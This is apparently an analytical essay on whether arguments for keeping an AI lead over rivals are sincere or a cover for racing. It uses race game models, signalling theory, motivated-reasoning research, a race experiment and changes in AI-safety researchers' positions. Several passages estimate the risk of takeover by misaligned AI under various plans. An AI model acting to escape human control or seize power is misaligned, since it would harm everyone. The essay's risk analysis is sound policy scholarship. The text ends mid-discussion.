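# Did the argument for staying ahead in AI follow beliefs about risk, or excuse racing?

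## The argument for staying ahead, and the beliefs it depends on

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many of the people involved also think that such systems could escape human control or give dangerous power to whoever owns them. A common justification for continuing is that someone will build the technology anyway, and that AI will go better if a particular careful company or democratic country stays ahead. This is the lead-based safety argument. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, usually counted in months. Critics think the argument serves profit and national power whatever its users believe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that much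 of the lobbying comes from the tech industry, but allow that some promoters of the race story probably believe it. The title of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the charge more directly. Defenders answer that people changed their positions as they saw evidence about how fast AI was advancing and how hard it would be to control.

To judge whether the argument followed beliefs about risk or excused racing, we need to know what someone who makes it has to believe. But people use much the same words for three different claims, which rest on different beliefs.

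### Where the argument came from

The idea is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared a future race for advanced AI with the race for the atomic bomb. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons between 1945 and 1964, often years apart. With AI, they thought, even a much shorter gap could be decisive. Once AI systems were designing their own successors, a state only a few months behind might be many technological generations behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. They also warned that a race would favour whoever was most relaxed about risk, because precautions take time. But they thought a winner that had avoided disaster might use its advantage to enforce safety rules on everybody and "go slow" from then on.

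Two years later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled this worry as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who succeeds if *e* = 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

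Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader, with safety level *s*, is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. So the second team holds back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, and has no reason to go higher. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety.

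This is the purest form of the lead-based argument, but safety in the formula depends on enmity as well as the lead. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity falls to 0.3, the outcome is just as safe. Extra competitors make disaster more likely. If enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 83% with two teams and 92% with five. No team in the model is inherently more careful than another. The most capable team wins, and it is as cautious as its position allows, so the model has no bearing on whose values ought to win.

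Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* clarified the value of winning by defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as an edge large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts that definition and lists the assumptions that make a race look sensible: that powerful AI is feasible soon, that controlling it confers such an advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or will be.

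### Three claims about a lead

One argument for staying ahead is that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down or stop, work on safety, and resume before anyone passes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should keep a healthy lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of it for alignment work, as Rendall and colleagues report. Outside the companies, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) also recommends extending the American lead over China to "buy more time to manage risks".

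The claim that a lead gives time for safety fails if the leader will not use the time that way. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the US government would treat a safety regime as an important goal. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

The second claim is that the leader's values shape the outcome, so it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one, and for a democracy to lead than an autocracy. The claim is more familiar when applied to countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, holds that the political system in which the best AI first appears will shape the rules for everyone, and warns that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to automate repression that now depends on human enforcers. For companies, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*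 (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four ways to reduce the risk. Karnofsky called this item highly controversial and noted that readers concerned with AI risk often assumed it did more harm than good.

A government that cares only about its own security needs to believe that losing the AI race would be bad for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that someone who says an American victory would be good for humanity needs to believe a stronger claim, that it would be much better for the world than the alternative. Rendall and colleagues reply to that claim that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

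The third claim is that a leader can raise other people's standards, by example or by bargaining from strength. Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. Anthropic makes the other two claims in its paper as well. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would press companies on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. A reader who rejects one of the three claims may still accept the paper's conclusion because of another.

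### Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

The argument for staying ahead depends mostly on two beliefs, one about takeoff speed and the other about recursive self-improvement. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Others expect the pace to depend on things AI cannot speed up as easily, such as building factories or running physical experiments.

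Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a powerful AI reliably act as its makers intend. At the easy end, the training methods that companies already use would also work on much stronger systems. In the middle, those methods would not be enough, but months or a few years of extra work on testing, monitoring and inspecting the models would solve the problem. At the hard end, the problem would need new science that could take decades, or would have no solution.

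The time claim depends most on alignment difficulty. The values claim depends more on takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff could turn a modest lead into dominance, while in a slow one rivals stay close enough to restrain the leader.

The standards claim depends on a fairly slow takeoff, so that rivals have time to copy the leader, and on safety taking few resources. The *AI 2040* scenario, a 2026 plan for slowing AI development through an international agreement, has a supplement on what a responsible leading company should do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains its reasoning on this point. If aligning an AI takes few resources, a leader can give its method away and competitors will use it, but competitors who are racing hard will ignore a method that still takes many.

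### How much lead, and how much work

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and needs *S* months of safety work before it can safely go further. During that work, its capabilities stand still while its rivals keep advancing. If *L* is 6 and *S* is 3, the leader finishes the work and resumes with a three-month lead. If *S* is 60, its rivals catch up after six months and then pass it, while it still has four and a half years of work left. A lead of 12 or 24 months would also be too short.

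Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives figures of this kind for different levels of political will. A leading company on its own has perhaps 2 to 9 months to spend, a determined US government might secure 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation could give about 10 years. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with that cooperation and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort, but still recommends putting most work into the plans that rely on company leads and small safety teams. That recommendation is consistent with preferring an agreement but not expecting one.

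The *AI 2040* supplement is even more pessimistic about what a lead can do. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its managers will accept a slowdown of several months. Even then, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. In the example's terms, its forecast puts *S* well above *L*.

If *S* is large, the remaining option is for the rivals to stop or slow down together, and then the size of anyone's lead hardly matters. Daniel Kokotajlo described one such arrangement in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the main *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent on alignment. A milder option is pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately slowing the growth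 of AI capabilities without stopping it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they illustrate how alignment difficulty changes the choice. If racing alone carries a chance *p* of a disaster worth 0, its value drops from 4 to 4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *p* passes one quarter. Each side would then rather hold back, provided it trusts the other to do the same. So a person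 who comes to think alignment is hard has two reasons to move from racing towards an agreement: the lead is too short, and the agreement is easier to get.

The example is too simple in a few ways. Nobody knows *S* in advance, and six months of safety work would probably be useful even if sixty were needed. *L* is uncertain too. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up or overtake. A leader that plans to use its whole lead could lose it sooner than expected.

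Uncertainty about *S* helps explain why support should peak in the middle. Lengthening a lead from 6 months to 18 helps the leader only if *S* is between 6 and 18 months. Someone who puts a 40% chance on that range therefore has a much stronger reason to want the longer lead than someone who puts 5% on it, whether because they think alignment is nearly solved or because they think it will take decades.

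It also matters how the leader gets its extra months. Suppose it will reach some dangerous level of capability in month 36 and its rival in month 39. It can stretch its lead from three months to nine by hurrying and arriving in month 30. Or its government can slow the rival, for instance by restricting its supply of chips, so that the rival arrives in month 45. Hurrying leaves the rival's date at month 39, or brings it closer if the rival speeds up in response. The leader gains six more months with the dangerous system in its own laboratory, which are useful only if safety research needs the newest models. It arguably does, since results from weaker systems may not carry over and stronger systems can do some of the research themselves. Slowing the rival delays its arrival by six months, which gives safety researchers more time whether or not they need the newest models.

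Without recursive self-improvement, a six-month lead amounts to six months of progress at the pace of human researchers. In a fast takeoff, it could grow to five years' worth. If the leader's AI speeds up its research tenfold while the rival, six months behind, has yet to reach that point, then over the next six months the leader makes 60 months of progress at the human pace and the rival makes 6. Counting its original lead of 6, the leader is now 60 months ahead. The rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, so the safety work has to fit into the same six months, and there may be more of it because there are five years of new capabilities to make safe.

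One reply is that AI will speed up safety research too. If it did so tenfold, an *S* of 60 would shrink to 6. The *AI 2040* supplement relies on a version of this. It advises the leading company to keep going until its systems can automate both AI research and safety work, then pause and use most of its lead while that labour is available. But the supplement predicts a limit, because people have to understand the AI's safety research before they can rely on it, and smarter AI would not make them understand it faster. Whether a fast takeoff helps or hurts the time claim depends on how much of safety research is limited by human understanding.

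### How support should move as beliefs change

The table shows which way a person's support for a lead should move if they learn one thing and everything else stays the same. The middle column covers the contest between democracy and autocracy.

| What the person comes to believe | Lead as time for safety work | Lead for the side with better values | Lead as a way to raise standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
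| Alignment is very easy | Falls: there is little work to find time for | Holds or rises: AI will obey whoever builds it | Falls: rivals' systems will be safe anyway |
| Alignment needs months of extra work | Peaks | Holds | Peaks, if the methods are cheap to copy |
| Alignment needs decades, or is impossible | Falls, and support moves to an agreement | Holds at first, then falls if nobody can control the result | Falls, except as leverage for an agreement |
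| Takeoff will be faster | Unclear: same months, more to make safe, perhaps faster safety research | Rises: a small lead can become dominance | Falls: rivals have less time to copy |
| Powerful AI is decades away | Falls: today's lead may not last | Falls, for the same reason | Little change |
| Rivals would keep an agreement | Falls | Falls somewhat | Rises if a lead helps to get the agreement, otherwise falls |
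| The leader will never spend its lead | Falls to almost nothing | Little change | Falls: there is no example to follow |

The argument that a careful company should stay ahead of a careless one resembles the democracy argument, but it depends differently on how hard alignment is. If alignment is very easy, a careless company will also produce an AI that does what it should, so care adds little. If alignment is hopeless, care helps only if it leads the company to stop. Support for the careful company should therefore rise and then fall as alignment gets harder, roughly as support for the time claim does.

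Support for a democratic lead is strongest if alignment is easy and weakens only when alignment is so hard that the AI would obey no government, rather than peaking in between. Someone who values a democratic lead for its own sake can therefore change their mind about alignment difficulty several times without having a reason to change their mind about the lead. This complicates any test of sincerity that looks for the two views to change together.

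## How rationalization could be told from changing one's mind

Support for a policy tracks belief if it changes when the beliefs its supporters give as reasons change. Rationalization is giving reasons for a conclusion that one holds out of self-interest and would keep without those reasons. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Someone who owns shares in the leading company may support a lead whatever they learn about alignment, and so may someone who values a democratic lead for its own sake, though different things would change their minds. People can also rationalize sincerely, which is one source of confusion about the charge. Critics who say that the argument for staying ahead excuses racing could mean that its users are lying, that they are fooling themselves, that companies hire people who already believe it, or just that it happens to suit them.

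### Four things the charge could mean

A liar does not believe the reasons they give. OpenAI described a data centre deal with the United Arab Emirates as a win for democracy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told 80,000 Hours that this "certainly looks cynical to me".

Listeners can learn something from a speaker who has an interest in misleading them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty (economists call this cheap talk) and a receiver who acts on it. If the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the message tends to be more informative the closer their preferences are.

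Suppose a company knows how risky its systems are, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and a government sets the strictness of its rules on the same scale. The government wants strictness to equal the risk, the company wants it 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The government cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would gain by understating it. But the company can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.7, and the government then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, 0.85 or 0.35. When the risk is exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is halfway between the two. It therefore prefers 0.85 when the risk is higher and 0.35 when it is lower, so it has no reason to misreport. A report of high risk is more precise, because it narrows the risk to a range 0.3 wide, compared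 with 0.7 for a report of low risk. If the company wanted rules laxer than the government did by 0.25 or more, none of its reports would be informative.

Self-deception is harder to detect than lying. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed psychological experiments and distinguished between wanting an accurate conclusion and wanting a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts that support it. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. But they accept the conclusion only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable, and strong arguments often force them to accept things they would rather not. A company leader who reasons this way would resist weak evidence that alignment is hard and give in to strong evidence, but so would an honest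 person with a high standard of proof.

Kunda also described an old objection to this research. Critics could explain every experiment without motives, because a self-serving conclusion might be more plausible given what the person already believed. The same problem arises with AI. Someone who founded a company because they thought a careful developer should lead would naturally go on thinking so.

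In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that a person who rationalizes acts first, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often ends up holding them. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between holiday destinations such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more.

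Cushman thinks this habit is useful on the whole, because instincts, habits and social norms carry information that deliberate reasoning lacks. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct may then conclude that heights are dangerous, which is true even though the belief played no part in the act. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) replies that inventing reasons after an act is not the typical form of rationalization, and that Cushman's account obscures some of the harm. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that rationalization is unlikely to be adaptive in many important applications. Building superintelligence is plausibly one of them, because natural selection had a very long time to shape infants' instincts about cliffs, while companies' competitive instincts have no comparable history with AI.

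Selection can produce the same result without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers accept the lead-based argument, and that 10% of those 200 and 1% of the others take jobs at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. The developer hires 20 people who accept the argument and 8 who don't, so 71% of its researchers accept it, compared with 20% of the field, without anyone changing their mind. Investors and boards can select chief executives in the same way. People who stop believing the argument may also leave, which would keep the company's position the same even though its members were following the evidence.

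Finally, a belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. A drug company can believe in its drug, make money from it and be right. Likewise, if the world is safer with a careful company ahead, the argument for staying ahead is sound even if it makes that company's owners rich.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence helps show whether someone is rationalizing only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is rationalizing, divided by the probability of seeing it if their argument follows their beliefs. Multiplying the odds of rationalization by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row starts from a 50% chance of rationalization.

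| Evidence | Probability if rationalizing | Probability if tracking beliefs | Likelihood ratio | New chance of rationalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A convenient statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| A costly act | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| No costly act | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A costly act, if insincere actors expect large gains from it later | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 43% |
| No costly act by someone who thinks alignment is easy | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 51% |

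The convenient statement provides almost no evidence, because nearly everyone in that position would make it. Ten such statements would raise the chance to about 85% if they were independent, but they are not, because a company that has settled on a message repeats it. The tenth speech therefore adds very little to the first.

The costly act tells us much more. Its absence tells us less, because even sincere people usually fail to do costly things.

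The last row shows that the test depends on what the person believes. Someone who thinks alignment is easy has no reason to slow down for it, so we learn nothing about their sincerity when they don't. It would be a mistake to apply one standard of sacrifice to everybody who defends a lead.

### Six tests

The most direct test is whether a person's position changes when their beliefs do. A person who tracks evidence changes their forecast first and their policy afterwards. If the policy changes first, perhaps after a large investment, and a more convenient forecast follows, Cushman's account of rationalization fits better. We can check the order if the person made forecasts with dates and probabilities, but not if they only expressed general concern. The test can wrongly suggest rationalization when someone's reasons never depended on the belief that changed, so we have to know which of the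 three claims about a lead they were making.

It also helps to know whether people gave anything up for their position. A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would be unlikely to take, because it gives up money, market position or power. A 2023 brief by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, sorts such signals in AI by when the sender bears the cost. A public promise to test models ties the sender's hands, because breaking it would damage their reputation. Large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Accounting for the use of chips in data centres is an installment cost, which continues in every future year. Research on making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, which the sender can recover over time, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. A company might fund the research for the sake of its products.

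*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises another consideration, "fakeability", or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it signals. A company can announce a safety team and give it no influence. Leaving a finished model unreleased for six months while rivals sell theirs is harder to fake.

Even a real sacrifice can mislead observers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could make sacrifices to look restrained, then wait, because it would have much more to gain later. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks like a sacrifice today may look trivial afterwards. They also discuss a "type shift", in which officials leave or those who stay change their aims, so an old signal becomes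 weak evidence of present intentions. Patell and Guest wrote about states, but companies change their leaders too, and a company that expects to dominate a vast market has a similar reason to be patient.

A third warning sign is reaching the same conclusion from opposite premises. A company might say that it has to hurry or lose its lead if AI is advancing quickly, and that it may as well continue if AI is advancing slowly, because there is no danger yet. Suppose someone is 70% confident that their company should push ahead, and thinks a set of tests is equally likely to show that alignment is easier or harder than they had thought. If the easier result would raise their confidence to 80%, the harder one has to lower it to 60%, because the two must average to the 70% they started with. They could reasonably keep the same conclusion with less confidence, but becoming more confident either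 way would be a mistake, whatever their motives. Two people at one company who support racing for opposite reasons may both be following their beliefs about risk, in which case selection into the company probably explains why they agree.

People whose arguments follow their beliefs should also hold themselves to the standard they apply to rivals. If a company defends its own new data centre as a precaution but calls a competitor's reckless, we can ask whether it would accept the same defence from the competitor. The difference in treatment is fair if the company has a good reason for it, such as a better record of testing before release. Claiming to be the careful one is not enough, because every competitor can claim the same.

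Critics have to pass this test too. The psychologist Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that even expert scientists sometimes evaluate evidence to fit the conclusions they want. He adds that motivated reasoning may lead us to notice it only in people who disagree with us. A campaigner who treats every safety measure as public relations, and every missing one as proof of greed, holds a view that no evidence could change.

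Comparing private and public reasons is the best way to catch a lie. A news report quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for instance, describes Biden officials as unusually blunt in private about beating China. But people who have deceived themselves will give the same reasons in private as in public, and a mismatch does not always reveal a lie. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940) that motives are reasons people declare for themselves and attribute to others, and that different social situations have their own typical sets of them. On this view, an email to an investor is no better evidence of what someone thinks than a speech is. An executive may talk about revenue to investors and about safety to recruits because those are the reasons each audience accepts, and may believe both. A private denial of the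 public reason, such as a message admitting that the company would never use its lead for safety work, would be strong evidence of a lie.

The last test is whether the person said in advance what would change their course, and then kept to it. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people were less biased when they expected to have to justify their judgments to others, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. This is a reason to give more weight to conditions that a company publishes before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked companies against promises they had made in 2023.

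A condition can fail as a test if it is too vague to break, or if it lapses whenever a rival moves ahead. The second kind is hard to judge. Someone who sincerely believes the lead-based argument would want that exception, since stopping while a careless rival continues might make things worse, but a company that always has a rival could use it indefinitely. Changing a condition doesn't prove bad faith. The change looks more sincere if it responds to evidence the company had said would matter, and less sincere if it comes just as the old condition is about to constrain the company.

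### A race in the laboratory

Racing is evidence of insincerity if people who believe in the danger would slow down. A laboratory game can partly test whether they would, because the experimenters can tell the players exactly how large the risk is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

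In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, or nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

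A small risk was worth taking in every group. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, and it carried a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum risk was 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and they expected people's taste for gambling, measured separately, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. After the opening round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in direct comparisons between the groups, but not in regressions that controlled for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

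The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was what the rival had just done. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the most detailed regressions, players who were further ahead were more cautious if both had chosen Safe in the round before. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of this analysis and 0.113 in the other, against the usual threshold of 0.05. Leaders who had just chosen Unsafe showed no such caution. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Players seem to have copied their rivals' risk-taking and responded only a little to the size of the risk.

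Many players chose Unsafe even though they knew the odds of a setback, so a company that rushes to match a rival may still believe its own warnings. The game offers only weak support for the claim that a lead gives a company time to work on safety. A player who is one step ahead can choose Safe for two rounds against an Unsafe rival before losing the lead, but the claim depends on leaders doing this, and it isn't clear that the players did.

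The game cannot show why any real company races. Its players risked a few pounds, for about twenty minutes, against one anonymous stranger they could not negotiate with. They had no shareholders, regulators or staff who might resign. A setback hurt only the winner, while a disaster with powerful AI could kill people who never entered the race. The players also did not have to defend their choices in public, where rationalization would show. Fernández Domingos and Han asked them afterwards why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe, but did not report the answers. Comparing those answers with the players' moves would have come closer to testing for rationalization than anything in the published results.

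Han received funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. A critic could ask whether that shaped the paper's emphasis on competitive pressure. Because the predictions were registered, outsiders can see that the headline finding was not one of them.

### Why a bad motive does not make the argument false

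Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a chief executive supports a longer lead because it will raise the share price, it may still be true that a rival is six months behind and that three months of safety work would prevent a disaster. Kunda's findings give some reason to expect decent arguments from motivated people, because they have to find justifications that look reasonable. But they tend to leave out the evidence on the other side, so a reader should spend less time on the executive's character and more on looking for considerations the executive did not want to find.

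Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would say alignment is manageable if it is, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the statement should barely change our beliefs about whether alignment is manageable. Some critics go further and treat the convenience of the claim as evidence against it. That is a fallacy unless the company would be less likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

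Motive matters when we have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders can check public benchmarks, but often cannot check how capable a company's unreleased models are or what its safety tests found. The time claim also depends on what the speaker will do, and motives are direct evidence of that. Someone can accept a company's estimate of how hard alignment is, because independent researchers agree with it, and still doubt its promise to slow down.

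## Whether researchers with no AI product to sell followed their beliefs

Many people who study AI races work for nonprofits or universities that sell no AI, so they make a useful comparison group for company executives. If the same beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty lead both groups to the same view of staying ahead, we don't need profit to explain the executives' view. Several of these researchers have also published their beliefs for a decade or more, so we can check whether their positions changed when their forecasts did.

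### From building superintelligence to banning it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reversed its position more completely than anyone else in the group. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 to bring about superintelligent AI sooner. Within a few years he came to think that a superintelligence would be catastrophic unless its designers gave it the right goals, and MIRI began working out how to build a safe one. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could repeatedly improve itself to put one project far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. If he was right, whoever built the first superintelligence would decide what happened next, so a careful team had to build it first.

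MIRI still expected a fast takeoff but became much more pessimistic about alignment. In late 2020 its director, Nate Soares, told supporters that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he did not expect humanity to solve alignment in time, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It now proposes an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which it thinks could take decades.

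MIRI's forecast changed more than two years before its policy did, which is the order we would expect if it was following the evidence. A lead of a few months is no use if safety needs decades of work. MIRI also told its donors that years of work had failed, which an organisation protecting its own interests would avoid. But that failure left MIRI needing a new purpose, and campaigning for a halt gave it one. MIRI proposed the halt a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and may have chosen that time because the public would finally listen.

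### Researchers who expected a slower takeoff

Between 2018 and 2020 many researchers moved away from Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that AI would transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. But in a slow takeoff, a company a few months ahead would have little chance of overpowering everyone else, because its rivals would have strong AI too.

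People who accepted this had less reason to care who came first and more reason to care how everybody behaved. Christiano's later position is consistent with that. In 2023, when he was running a nonprofit, he wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world could unite behind one. Meanwhile, he thought companies could defensibly continue if they had good plans for detecting and responding to danger. This shows that his beliefs and policy views matched at one moment, so it is weaker evidence than MIRI's change.

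In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, and took seriously the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still wanted projects to collaborate, because a race would reward whoever skimped on safety. In a 2026 paper he counted only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of old age or disease if technology does not improve. Under many assumptions, he found that the best plan was to develop powerful AI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully. He could reach this conclusion without believing that alignment had become easier, because it depended on whose interests he counted. Checking only whether his beliefs about risk had changed would therefore miss his reason.

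### The 2022 argument about slowing down

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) complained that people who feared extinction had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed stopping the dangerous kind as unrealistic. She pointed out that people often give up valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries avoid cloning humans even though they have no explicit agreement to do so.

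Grace's friends usually replied that somebody less careful would win the race. She answered with a game in which two players each own 10 units and decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither takes anything. But if either builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything.

Grace worked out the payoffs for a 50% chance of destruction, and her rules also give the payoffs for any other chance *p*. Building alone is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 if both players hold back. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10.

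| Chance of destruction | Building while the rival holds back (holding back gives 0) | Building while the rival builds (holding back gives −10) | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | −2 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | Never build |

In the game, the best choice changes at a 45% risk of extinction and again at 90%. MIRI is pessimistic enough to fall above 90%, where a rival's decision to build is no reason to build as well. The numbers are invented, and the game treats extinction as only ten times as bad as the cost of the research, so real players should become cautious at much lower risk.

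Grace was fairly moderate about the risk. In a survey she cited, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, and she said about half the respondents were more pessimistic than she was. She based her case for slowing down at that level of risk on a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between speed and safety and each player's safety work partly helps the other.

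In one example, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A rival puts all its effort into speed. Even with a safe AI, the rival has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity. If you race too, each side wins half the time. If you spend everything on safety, you certainly lose, but half of your safety work benefits the rival.

Concentrating on safety and losing turns out to be better than racing. If a good future counts as 1 and everything else as 0, which simplifies Grace's version slightly, racing is worth 0.86 when you win and 0.86 × 0.95, about 0.82, when the rival wins, for an average of 0.84. Concentrating on safety cuts the danger from the rival's AI from 14% to 7%, so the result is worth 0.93 × 0.95, or 0.88. This depends on the rival using your safety work. If less than about a sixth of it carried over, racing would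 be better.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2011 comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, replied that Grace was asking for more than people were concerned enough to support. He argued that most AI companies spent almost nothing on safety, so they were unlikely to give up highly profitable products for it. He preferred to ask for research that could demonstrate the danger to sceptics, because good evidence would make every other measure easier, including a halt. He also thought people at the companies who believed the risk was low had credible reasons to continue, such as fearing a permanent Chinese dictatorship more than an AI takeover.

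### The best case for a lead

Shulman made a fuller argument to 80,000 Hours in July 2024. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. He thinks AI takeover also becomes a real threat then, so extra time would help most at that point. Having six months instead of two for certain alignment tasks could make an enormous difference. He therefore thought 2023 was the wrong time for a pause, and he would have supported that year's public statement on the risk of extinction but not the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

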